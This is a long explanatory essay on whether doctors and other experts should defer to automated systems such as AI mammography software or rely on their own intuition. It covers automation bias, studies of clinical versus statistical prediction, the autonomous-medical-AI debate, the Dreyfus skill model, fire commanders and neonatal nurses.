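# Deferring to a system's judgment over an expert's intuition: safety risk or safeguard?

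## What it means to defer to a system, and how deference goes wrong

Deferring to a system means adopting its judgment because it is the system's, even where one's own judgment differs. Overruling it means acting on one's own judgment against its advice. Doctors, pilots, judges and plant operators increasingly face this choice because software now gives them a diagnosis, a warning or a risk score about cases they have spent years learning to judge for themselves. Cockpit automation and computer readings of heart traces raised the choice decades ago, and image classifiers and language models have raised it again. Following a good system helps people avoid many of their own mistakes, but it also lets the system's mistakes through, and a person who always follows may in time lose the skill needed to catch them.

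In Germany's breast cancer screening program, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently, and if either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall her for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 12 sites where, from July 2021 to February 2023, radiologists could choose to read through a viewer with AI built in. (Vara, which makes the viewer, employs some of the paper's authors.) The software tagged the images it rated least suspicious as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the images it rated most suspicious, about 1.5% of examinations, it used a feature called the safety net. The radiologist first read these images with no alert on the screen. If she marked them as unsuspicious, an alert appeared with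 the suspect region marked, and she had to accept or reject it.

At that point the radiologist has found nothing suspicious and the system has flagged a lesion. This happened in 2,233 of the 260,739 examinations in the AI-supported group. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts and rejected 1,156. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 diagnoses of breast cancer, which Eisemann and colleagues believe the programme would otherwise have missed. When the study came out, nobody could tell whether the radiologists were right to reject the other alerts, since a missed cancer may take two or three years to become apparent.

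### Consulting, weighing and deferring

A radiologist might click "accept" on an alert for different reasons. She might look again at the marked region, now see a faint cluster of calcium specks, and change her mind because of what she sees. In that case she has consulted the system but relied on her own reading. Or she might see a shadow that she would normally let pass, weigh the alert as further evidence, and decide that the two together are enough to send the case to the conference. Or she might look again, still see nothing, and send the case anyway because the software flagged it. She has deferred to the system only in this last case. The figure of 1,077 accepted alerts includes all three, as do many statistics on how often people "follow" AI.

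Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, draws a philosophical version of this distinction, between letting a reliable system's output replace the user's own reasons and adding it to them as one more reason. The argument for replacement is that if the system reliably does better than the user, mixing the user's opinion back in will tend to make the result worse. Lange prefers treating the output as one more reason, partly because AI systems give few of the signs, such as hesitation or visible confusion, by which people notice that a human expert is out of her depth. Even so, his working rule is to defer by default, and he lists four circumstances in which the user should stop.

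Agreeing with a system is different from deferring to it. In 1,726 further examinations, the safety net was triggered but showed no alert because the radiologist had already marked the images as suspicious. She agreed with the software without an alert to influence her. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, notes that a high rate of agreement may show only that person and machine tend to reach the same answers. For that reason, 20 of the experiments had people commit to an answer before they saw the AI's.

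### Systems that advise and systems that act

The German software could only advise, but other systems have more authority. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005), written for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, sets out the levels of authority a system can have. At the lower levels, a system recommends a course of action, or draws up a plan and waits for approval. People usually call the second arrangement a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve the output before it takes effect. At a higher level, the system goes ahead unless its supervisor intervenes. Above that, it acts and reports afterwards, or does not report at all. Miller warns that a right to intervene guarantees little, since the person may not manage it in time, and a late intervention can itself destabilise the system.

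Some systems leave no time for anyone to step in. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) lists airbags, anti-lock brakes, implanted defibrillators and some defensive weapons as examples. It contrasts them with medical, legal and investment advice, where there may be time to think over a recommendation, ask a colleague or look into it further.

These differences change what it means to defer. When a system only advises, someone has to act on its advice to defer to it. When a system acts unless stopped, people can defer by doing nothing, so an operator who trusts it and one who has stopped paying attention produce the same result. With an airbag, the only human judgment comes beforehand, from the engineers who set the trigger and the people who decide to install it.

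A system meant only to advise can also end up making decisions in practice. Radiologists in the German study spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those with no tag. The tagged images may have been easier to read. But if people only glance at a tag and confirm it, the tag starts to become a decision that stands unless somebody objects.

### Four outcomes, and two ways of going wrong

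Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow or reject it, which gives four possible outcomes. Here the German alerts are sorted into those outcomes. An alert counts as right if doctors later confirmed a cancer.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | The system prevents an error (204 cancers found) | Under-reliance (an unknown share of 1,156 alerts) |
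| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance (873 alerts accepted, no cancer confirmed) | The person prevents an error (the rest of the 1,156) |

Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. The right-hand column has a total but no breakdown, which is a common problem outside the laboratory. For example, a hospital learns much more about the warnings its doctors act on than about the ones they dismiss.

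It is harsh to call all 873 alerts over-reliance, because accepting an alert only sent the case to the conference, where colleagues dismissed about 540 of the alerts without a recall. The remaining 337 women were recalled for tests that found no cancer, and screening programmes tolerate a fair number of such recalls to find one tumour. More than a third of the recalls that followed an accepted alert led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in seven recalls across the whole AI-supported group. That is a good yield, but the software and the radiologists both contributed to it, because the radiologists had first rejected half of the alerts.

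Raees and Papangelis come close to saying that people should aim for no over-reliance at all. They hold that someone who follows every recommendation of a highly accurate system is merely complying with it, however good the results, because she is not telling right advice from wrong. A defender of deference can reply that overruling the system may lead to more errors. If a system is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions, a person who always follows it makes ten errors, all of them over-reliance. If she overrules it in ten cases chosen no better than chance, she will on average reject one piece of wrong advice and nine pieces of right advice, and make 18 errors. Overruling reduces her errors only if more than half of the advice she overrules is wrong. The threshold is different where a missed tumour does far more harm than a needless test, but she still needs some ability to tell when the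 system is likely to be wrong.

Over-reliance comes in two forms. The first, a commission error, is acting on wrong advice. Some machines that record heart traces also print a diagnosis. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, describes a study in which clinicians accepted a mistaken reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. One patient in ten received heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners they didn't need.

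An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 senior medical students prescribed from lists that each contained one dangerous drug. They missed the danger in 49% of scenarios with no alert system and in 78% with a system that failed to flag it, although the researchers had told them to check every alert against a drug reference. Psychologists attribute both kinds of error to automation bias, the tendency to give automated output more weight than it deserves and to neglect other evidence.

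Omission errors fit the table only if silence counts as advice, and it should, since people plainly treat it that way. They are also harder to catch, because a false alert creates a disagreement that somebody can look into, while a missing alert does not. In the German study, the "normal" tag carried this risk. Doctors sent 8,032 examinations to a consensus conference despite the tag, recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers. Not all of this was overruling, since often one of the two readers was not using the AI viewer and never saw the tag. Twenty cancers is a small number for 1,905 recalls, but the software had, in effect, cleared those 20 women.

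### What "safer" can mean

People who call deference a safeguard and people who call it a risk are often measuring different things. One measure is the average number of wrong decisions over a period such as a year. Another is the number of catastrophes. A practice could halve the number of small mistakes and still lead to deaths if, on rare occasions, it let through a disaster that an alert person would have stopped. A third measure is the capacity to recover, meaning whether people notice when the system fails and can still do the job without it.

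One practice can do well on the first measure and badly on the last. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the software had closed the examinations tagged "normal" without anyone reading them. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read. Compared with ordinary double reading, the programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers, close to the 17.6% gain it achieved when people read everything, and it would have recalled 15% fewer women. That screening would have missed the 20 cancers in examinations tagged "normal". This is a clear improvement in average error, and by that measure a hospital that insisted on reading every image would gain little from the extra work.

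Recovery would be harder, because with more than half of the images going unread, radiologists would have no routine way of noticing that the software had begun to clear cancers it used to catch. Software of this kind does go out of calibration. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that when Google's mammography AI ran on live cases at 12 sites, the incoming data differed enough from the earlier data that the system's thresholds needed resetting. This was a trial run in which the AI's output did not affect anyone's care. Had the software been closing cases by itself, the first sign might have been women returning with tumours a year or two later. Radiologists would also have had less practice at reading ordinary images unaided.

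The risk of catastrophe is harder to judge in this example. A faulty model can miss cancers at every site that uses it, whereas a tired radiologist misses them only in the scans she reads. Vara updated its AI models three times during the study, and nothing suggests that any update went wrong, but a bad one would have reached all of those sites.

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The more of a task automation takes over, the better people do while it works and the worse they do when it breaks down. It is unclear how far this applies to current AI because, as catlab (2026) points out in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, the evidence comes entirely from studies of trained operators doing bounded tasks. Generative AI gathers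 the information, analyses it, picks an answer and specifies the action, all for people who may have no training in the subject. Unlike a radiologist who once read mammograms without software, these users may have no skill of their own to fall back on when the system fails.

There are three broad positions on when to defer to a system. The first holds that people should defer to any system with a better record than their own, because overruling it adds more errors than it removes. The second holds that they should trust experienced intuition, the judgment a skilled person reaches without conscious steps, because it draws on patterns from many past cases that calculative rationality, or reasoning by explicit rules about separate features, leaves out. The third holds that they should defer only under conditions stated in advance. In Lange's version, users do not defer when a case lies outside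 the domain in which the system has proved itself, when the system shows bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable source disagrees with it, or when they know something it plausibly did not take into account. Under that rule, the German radiologist would normally accept the alert, but she would reject it if she knew, say, that the marked region was a scar from an operation the software had no record of.

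## The case for deferring to the system

Most arguments for deference still start from *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), by the psychologist Paul Meehl. The book reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The outcomes ranged from academic success to recidivism and violence. Kahneman and Klein report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that the formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

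To build one of these simple formulas, a researcher takes past cases with known outcomes and uses regression, a standard statistical method, to work out how much weight to give each piece of information. For a new case, the formula multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. This is mechanical prediction, meaning the same inputs always give the same answer.

In 2000 William Grove and four colleagues pooled 136 comparisons of mechanical prediction with clinicians' judgment, most of them from clinical psychology and medicine. Mechanical prediction did better in 63, clinicians did better in 8, and there was no clear difference in 65. Mechanical prediction had a large lead on tasks such as predicting college grades, suicide attempts and the length of psychiatric hospital stays, and diagnosing throat infections.

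The formula had no advantage in more than half of these studies. People who favour deference consider a tie good enough, because a formula costs almost nothing to run and leaves the clinician free for other work. They also point out that the clinicians did better in only about 6% of the studies. The formula's advantage seems to be modest. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners, found statistical methods only "somewhat" more accurate overall.

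### Why formulas do better

The main reason to defer to a system is its consistency. A clinician who reads the same file on two occasions often reaches different conclusions, perhaps because she is tired or still thinking about her last patient. A formula applies the same weights every time. Kahneman and Klein cite a 2008 meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth in which consistency accounted for much of algorithms' advantage over people.

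Formulas also use weak cues, pieces of information that shift the odds only slightly. These cues mislead so often that a person may never learn they matter. A regression on hundreds of past cases can detect them, and the formula then counts them in every case.

Meehl thought that clinicians discussing an individual patient consistently neglected base rates, or how common an outcome is in general. Suppose that 5 in 100 borrowers default on their loans, and that 60% of future defaulters seem nervous at interview, compared with 20% of everyone else. Out of 100 applicants, 3 future defaulters and 19 good borrowers will seem nervous, so a nervous applicant has only about a 14% chance of defaulting. A loan officer who trusts her impression will turn away many good customers. A formula built from past loans already takes the 5% default rate into account.

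The weights can be crude. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) discusses formulas that give every cue equal weight, and how one such formula could help the Denver police choose a bullet. If such formulas can compete with experts, it is unlikely to be because they contain more knowledge.

### Goldberg's models of clinicians

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, found a way to measure how much accuracy experts lose through inconsistency. He used ratings that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists, who rated 861 psychiatric patients from their personality-test profiles on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Every patient had a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis, so Goldberg could check the ratings. Meehl had picked a task that ought to favour clinicians. According to professional lore, psychotic and neurotic profiles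 differed in their overall pattern, which a formula that adds up separate scores should miss.

For each clinician, Goldberg ran a regression that predicted the clinician's ratings from the 11 scores in the profile, without using the patients' real diagnoses. The resulting model used the clinician's own weights, including any mistaken ones. It left out any subtler patterns she had noticed, as well as the effect of bad days on her ratings.

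The models' diagnoses were more accurate than those of the people they imitated. Goldberg measured accuracy as the correlation between the predicted and actual diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Judge or formula | Accuracy across all 861 patients |
|---|---|
| Best possible weighted sum of the 11 scores | 0.46 |
| Three scores added, two subtracted, all with equal weight | 0.44 |
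| Most accurate model of a clinician | 0.43 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians' ratings | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Typical model of a clinician | 0.31 |
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |

Of the 29 models, 25 beat their own clinician. A model might do well simply because Goldberg tested it on the same cases he had used to build it, so he also built models on some of the patients and tested them on the rest. Models built on half of the patients beat their clinicians in 86% of comparisons, those built on a seventh in 79%, and those built on a tenth, or 86 patients, still in 72%.

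Goldberg's algebra shows where the difference comes from. It uses four quantities:

- *Rₑ* is how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnosis (0.46).
- *G* is how closely the predictions from the clinician's weights match those from the best weights (0.68 for the typical clinician).
- *Rₛ* is how well the model predicts the clinician's own ratings (0.77).
- *C* is how far the clinician picks up real patterns that a weighted sum misses (0.08).

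The accuracy of the model is *G* × *Rₑ*, or 0.31. The accuracy of the clinician is

*G* × *Rₑ* × *Rₛ* + *C* × √(1 − *Rₑ*²) × √(1 − *Rₛ*²).

With the typical values, the first part comes to 0.24 and the second to about 0.05, which together are close to the 0.28 that Goldberg measured. So the typical clinician lost 0.07 by departing from her own weights and got 0.05 back from insight that the model lacked. Her insight was real, but it was worth less than the inconsistency that came with it. (Not every departure is inconsistency, since some may follow a stable rule too complex for a weighted sum. But Goldberg cites earlier research in which such models predicted judges about as well as the judges' own repeated ratings did.)

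The gain was small, and neither the typical clinician nor her model performed the task well. A model also reproduces any misconceptions the clinician has. Still, Goldberg improved on expert judgment without any information about who was right, by applying the experts' own policies consistently.

### The argument from noise

Kahneman later built a general argument on this kind of finding with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in their book *Noise* (2021). By noise they mean unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be the same, whether between two professionals or within one professional on different days. They contrast it with bias, which is error in a consistent direction. If error is measured by the average squared miss, the two add up:

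mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Suppose a doctor overestimates patients' hospital stays by 3 days on average, and her errors have a standard deviation of 4 days. Her mean squared error is 3² + 4² = 25. A formula with the same bias and no noise would have a mean squared error of 9. Even a noiseless formula with a larger bias, of 4 days, would have a mean squared error of 16, which is still lower than hers. People who accept the argument are therefore not much troubled by evidence that a system has a systematic flaw. They want to know whether the flaw causes more error than the combined bias and noise of the people the system would replace.

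Experts also find it hard to notice noise in their own judgments, because they see each case once and each judgment feels right at the time. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Feedback from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as sure that he understood each candidate.

But the argument also supports averaging the judgments of several people, which reduces noise too. In Goldberg's data, averaging worked better than modelling. The average of all 29 clinicians scored 0.35, compared with 0.31 for the typical model, and modelling that average made it slightly worse. Goldberg objected that averaging was impractical because every clinician would have to judge every case. But a hospital or screening programme that can afford second opinions, such as the German programme with its two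 radiologists, can already reduce noise without deferring to software.

### Tasks with strong cues

The usual objection to this evidence is that the formulas outperformed experts on tasks where nobody could do well. Kahneman and Klein, who raise this objection themselves, use "validity" for how reliably the cues available in a task indicate what is the case or what will happen. They conclude that the studies in Meehl's tradition show people doing worse than algorithms where validity is low. The formulas in those studies were often wrong too, but less often than people were. None of the studies showed clinicians missing a strong cue that the algorithm had found. People usually learn strong cues when feedback is quick.

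One answer is that weak-cue tasks are common and important. Lenders now largely use algorithms to decide on personal loans, and Kahneman and Klein both consider this a clear improvement because the decisions are faster, cheaper and fairer, although Klein is more sceptical of formal methods than Kahneman. They also think algorithms do better than people at the opposite extreme, in highly predictable tasks such as running airport trains, where people fail only because their attention lapses.

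Inconsistency also lowers accuracy when experts are doing fairly well. Goldberg's patients came from seven hospitals and clinics. At the one where the psychologists were most accurate, with an average of 0.43, each of the 29 models was more accurate than the clinician it was based on when he built the models on that clinic's full set of 200 patients. He also describes an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people learned, with feedback, to judge figures by size, shape and colour. The right answer depended on combinations of these features, which should have put a weighted sum at a disadvantage. By the end, one participant's judgments correlated 0.84 with the right answers, and a weighted-sum model of those judgments reached 0.89. This is a single person on an artificial task, but the model was more accurate even though the person had strong cues and good feedback.

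These answers support the point about consistency, but they do not show that a system will outperform a good doctor at diagnosis, because Kahneman and Klein class medicine as an environment of fairly high validity. Anyone who wants doctors to defer in all diagnosis and treatment needs newer evidence than Meehl's.

### The argument for autonomous AI

Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026) that in the cognitive parts of medicine, AI working alone is likely to give better care than physicians, with or without AI. They expect such systems to be ready for real use in "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030.

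They begin by claiming that language models already match or outperform physicians at five tasks: getting the relevant information from the patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease. In one of the studies they cite, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internists who worked on a subset. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) has since reported a similar result for Microsoft's system.

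Having the machine gather information breaks with the older argument. Meehl's formulas needed someone to collect the facts and turn them into scores, and Goldberg thought people would still have to discover new cues even where formulas made the predictions. According to the JAMA article, a machine can take the patient's history as well.

Next they argue that the gap will grow, because AI is improving quickly while physicians who rely on it may lose skill. Finally, they hold that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, adding a person to correct it makes the results worse. They base this on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments and a review of 52 clinical studies. One cause they give is algorithm aversion, the reluctance to follow an algorithm even when it is known to be more accurate. They also cite chess as a precedent. Computers playing alone had overtaken even the best teams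 of people and computers by 2017, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

Emanuel said in an interview (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*) that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it can introduce errors of their own, and that the better the AI, the more likely a correction is to be a mistake. In a hypothetical example, a doctor reviews 10,000 AI decisions, fixes half of the AI's errors, and wrongly overrules 2% of its correct decisions.

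| AI accuracy | AI's errors | Errors she fixes | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 500 | 180 | 680 |
| 99% | 100 | 50 | 198 | 248 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 5 | 200 | 205 |

The doctor's skill is the same in every row, but she prevents almost a third of the errors when she works with the weakest AI and causes nearly all of the errors when she works with the strongest. She would reduce the 99% system's errors overall only if she wrongly overruled fewer than about 1 in 200 of its correct decisions.

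The example assumes that she overrules the AI just as often after it improves, which a sensible doctor might not do. It also counts every error equally, but the five errors she fixes in the last row could matter more than the 200 she adds if, for example, the five are missed tumours and the 200 are needless tests.

Two of the four authors stand to gain if their conclusion is accepted. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company that he says was founded to prove that AI could outperform humans at the core cognitive work of medicine. His father, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and was an early investor in OpenAI, whose models feature in the evidence. The other two authors work at the University of Pennsylvania. Emanuel is a bioethicist who once advised the White House on health policy, and Baker-Butler is a research fellow.

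These interests are a reason to look closely at how the authors chose their evidence, though they don't refute the argument. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the authors dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But they rely on results from GPT-4 and o3, which newer models have also replaced. The age of the evidence probably helps their case on raw ability, since later models tend to be better. The more serious weakness, whatever the models' age, is that nearly all of the results come from written cases and simulated patients. The cardiologist Eric Topol objected that, for this reason, the claim "remains unproven" in real medicine.

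Emanuel and Baker-Butler admit that they need more real-world evidence. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) published their reply to his criticism that AI does well when someone else has already selected the facts. The reply cites a study of 461 actual patient visits in which the AI questioned patients itself through a structured online chat. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) reports that 77.1% of the AI's treatment recommendations were optimal, compared with 67.1% of those from the physicians, who had access to the AI's recommendations. This is one study, but it is much closer to ordinary practice than the simulations are.

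The older argument from consistency does not fully apply to these systems. A regression formula always gives the same answer to the same case, but a language model can give different answers because it usually chooses its words partly at random. Rewording a question may also change the answer. Such a system may well be more accurate than a doctor, but people who favour it have to show that it is also less noisy, which they could take for granted with Meehl's formulas.

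The authors make an exception to deference for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians and the two work best together, so their argument would leave the German radiologists in place. They also accept that surgery and childbirth still need human hands. Axios' *Future of Health Care* reports that Emanuel has also joined Wachter and Alon Bergman in calling for a licensing regime for autonomous clinical AI, similar to the one for doctors.

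The American Medical Association still rejects the conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop", and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Emanuel himself told Southwick that hospitals will need skilled doctors who can work without AI when a power cut or cyberattack takes the computers offline. If AI does most of the diagnosing, it is unclear how those doctors will get enough practice.

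## The case for trusting experienced intuition

The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an applied mathematician at Berkeley, made an influential case against deferring to computers. They argued that intuition is the best part of what a skilled person knows, and that a rule-based program leaves it out. The psychologist Gary Klein came to admire intuition by interviewing fire commanders about their hardest decisions. Both accounts trace intuition to experience of past cases.

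### Five stages of skill

The Dreyfus brothers developed their model with US Air Force funding. *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980) draws on flight manuals, interviews with pilots, research on chess players and one man's account of learning to improvise jazz. They later revised the stages. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus, 2004) illustrates the final version with someone learning to drive.

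A novice driver follows rules based on things anyone can recognise without experience, such as changing to second gear when the speedometer reads ten. These rules often fail. For example, the car stalls if she changes up too soon on a hill. An advanced beginner has driven enough to use cues that nobody can define exactly, such as the sound of a racing engine, to decide when to change gear.

A competent driver notices so much that she has to choose what to attend to. Leaving a motorway on a curved ramp, she thinks about her speed, the road surface and how much of a hurry she is in. She decides she is going too fast, then works out whether to brake or ease off the accelerator. Because the choice was hers, she is relieved if the car holds the curve and shaken if it starts to skid.

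A proficient driver feels at once that she is going too fast, but still has to decide what to do. An expert takes her foot off the accelerator and presses the brake by the right amount without having to decide.

Dreyfus thinks a learner starts with rules and ends with cases, which reverses the traditional view that people start with examples and extract better and better rules from them. He also thinks that nobody gets past competence without emotional involvement. A learner who takes her successes and failures to heart and replays them strengthens the responses that worked, while one who retreats to rules stays merely competent. His evidence is Patricia Benner's research on student nurses, in which those who resisted involvement stagnated and eventually got worse. But the causation could also run the other way, since a student who isn't improving may well stop caring.

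### Special cases instead of rules

In the 1980s companies tried to sell expertise as software. Engineers interviewed specialists, wrote down the rules they seemed to use and programmed those rules into "expert systems". Edward Feigenbaum, a leading promoter of the idea, suggested such rules to specialists. *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, reports that the specialists would agree with a rule, then add that anyone who had seen enough patients would know it wasn't true. Feigenbaum complained that knowledge at this point "threatens to become ten thousand special cases".

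The brothers thought expert knowledge was exactly this. They cite an estimate that a chess master can distinguish roughly 50,000 types of position, and they suspect an expert driver knows a similar number of traffic situations. If someone asks an expert for her rules, she recites the ones she learned at school and no longer uses. A computer can apply those rules faster and more accurately than a beginner, but the result will be "at best competent".

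Experts who can't state their rules may still be following them unconsciously. Feigenbaum compared expertise to tying shoelaces, which people first do step by step and later do without thinking about the steps. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, concede that this view is "not provably mistaken". They find it implausible because experts respond so quickly and easily, and because programs built on it had failed to reach expert level.

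The brothers call the rule-based reasoning of the first three stages calculative rationality. Experts also reason when they have time, but they use what the brothers call deliberative rationality. An expert steps back from her intuition and tests it by asking whether she is looking at the situation in the right way, rather than rebuilding the decision from rules.

She needs to ask because of what they call tunnel vision. Suppose a doctor decides on Monday that a patient has flu. On Tuesday she may attribute a new rash to the medicine, and on Wednesday she may attribute his confusion to fever. Each step is reasonable given the one before, but a doctor who started with a different reasonable guess might by now be treating him for meningitis. The brothers recommend trying other ways of seeing the case and consulting people who disagree.

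So trusting intuition, as they mean it, is compatible with taking advice. The safety net in the German screening programme could even support deliberative rationality, because it lets the radiologist form her own view and then gives her a reason to look again. She goes against their recommendation only if she defers to the alert.

### Chess at five seconds a move

Stuart Dreyfus tried to show that expert play doesn't depend on calculation. He had Julio Kaplan, an international master, play chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. Meanwhile Kaplan had to add up numbers he heard at about one a second, which was supposed to keep the analytical part of his mind busy. Kaplan more than held his own over a series of games.

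This is a good demonstration but weak evidence. It involved one player, and the brothers don't report the number of games, the scores, or how Kaplan did against the same opponent when he wasn't adding. The opponent also had only five seconds a move, so the games can't show how much better either man would have played with time to think.

Larger studies support part of the claim. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* found that a top grandmaster's rated skill was only slightly lower when he played about six grandmasters at once, which left him little time to look ahead. In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) showed 63 players, from candidate masters to some of the best in the world, 56 positions for five seconds each. The players judged which side was ahead, and by how much, on a seven-point scale, and the researchers compared their answers with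 a strong chess program's. Stronger players were more accurate, and skill accounted for 44% of the variation in error. Five seconds is too short for much analysis, so strong players seem to see more at a glance.

The same experiment counts against the brothers' explanation. If experts grasp a position as a whole, without picking out its parts, the number of pieces should make no difference. But the players judged crowded positions, with about 25 pieces, less accurately than simpler ones with about 16. This fits a rival theory that two of the researchers had proposed earlier, in which experts quickly assemble the whole picture from smaller familiar patterns.

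Difficulty greatly affects how often even very strong chess players make mistakes. Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* describes a study in which having one more blunder among five available moves affected the error rate about as much as a 600-point difference in rating, roughly the gap between a candidate master and the best players in history. Time had no effect on errors unless players had less than ten seconds for a move. However, Chassy and colleagues cite an experiment in which players at all levels improved on their first idea in complex positions when they had five minutes to think. An expert's first impression is valuable, but in a hard case she may do better by thinking longer.

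### How fire commanders decide

Fire commanders have less time to decide than chess players usually do, and their mistakes have more serious consequences. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 commanders, with 23 years of experience on average, about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently and asked how he had chosen.

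At 127 of the decision points, the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and took the action that suited it. The researchers found evidence of commanders comparing options side by side at fewer than 12% of the decision points, although the method in textbook decision theory is to list the options, score each one and pick the best. Most commanders said that they hadn't made a decision. About 78% of the choices took less than a minute.

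From these interviews the researchers built the recognition-primed decision model, which works like this:

1. The commander takes in the scene, including cues such as the colour of the smoke, the likely path of the fire and whether anyone is inside.
2. He recognises the situation as typical of a kind he knows. This tells him what to expect next and brings to mind a few standard actions, the most usual one first.
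3. If he has time, he imagines carrying out the first action in this particular place.
4. If it works in his imagination, he gives the order. If he foresees a problem he changes the plan, or drops it and considers the next action.
5. He compares what happens with what he expected, and reassesses the situation if they don't match.

A fire commander led his crew into a burning house and aimed water at what looked like the source of the fire, at the back. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was getting very hot yet was strangely quiet. The commander did not know why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement below them. He credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues thought he had noticed that the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect did not fit the pattern of an ordinary house fire.

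Another commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging from the supports of a sign. He thought of the standard harness, imagined turning her over to fasten it from the front, and rejected it as too dangerous. He rejected a rescue strap for a similar reason. In less than a minute, he had settled on the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which buckles from behind. But ladder belts are made for firefighters in thick coats, and the woman slipped through. She survived because a second crew on a ladder below caught her. Afterwards the commander realised that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. This had not occurred to him because firefighters no longer thought of rope as a main rescue tool.

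The overpass case shows a weakness of stopping at the first workable option. Someone who depends on recognition may miss a better option that her training has taught her to forget. A system might help if it can list alternatives in under a minute.

The study is better evidence of how commanders decide than of how well they decide. The researchers say they were not studying whether the decisions were correct. They relied on the commanders' memories, sometimes had to suggest the alternative options themselves, and did not formally check whether different coders would classify a decision the same way.

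They also recorded a fire unlike any the local crews had dealt with, which burned for almost a week at an oil pumping station. The crews made only 10 of 22 decisions there by recognition. They deliberated in groups over many of the others and eventually called in consultants. Klein and Kahneman later concluded that whether an expert's recognition deserves trust depends on how predictable the task is and how much chance she has had to learn it.

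### The neonatal nurses

The best-known medical example is Crandall and Getchell-Reiter's 1993 study of nurses who look after premature and sick newborns. Kahneman and Klein report that these nurses could spot babies developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how, but the researchers took them back through particular cases and drew out the cues they had reacted to. Some of these cues were not yet in textbooks or journals, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A follow-up study confirmed the cues with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training programme.

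Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used the same interview method to study how nurses recognise necrotising enterocolitis, a bowel disease that kills 20 to 40% of the babies who get it. Textbooks often listed the signs without separating early ones from late ones, which was little help because most babies in intensive care show each early sign at some point. Experienced nurses looked for combinations. A swelling abdomen made them watch more closely. If a second early bowel sign appeared with signs of infection, such as a change in the baby's colour or activity, they usually called a doctor or the nurse in charge. A hard or discoloured abdomen meant an emergency.

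These studies show that nurses can notice signs that textbooks and tests have missed, which is a strong reason not to dismiss a nurse's concern just because a test came back negative. They don't show how often the nurses were right. Militello asked each nurse for a case in which her suspicion proved correct, and then for one false alarm and one miss, so a hospital can't use the answers to estimate how many false alarms there are for every baby the nurses save.

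Militello also compared 14 nurses whose managers had named them as experts with 5 who had spent only one to three years in intensive care. She was surprised to find few differences in how the two groups assessed the disease. Five nurses are too few for a firm conclusion, but perhaps nurses can learn this skill in two years on the ward, without seeing tens of thousands of cases.

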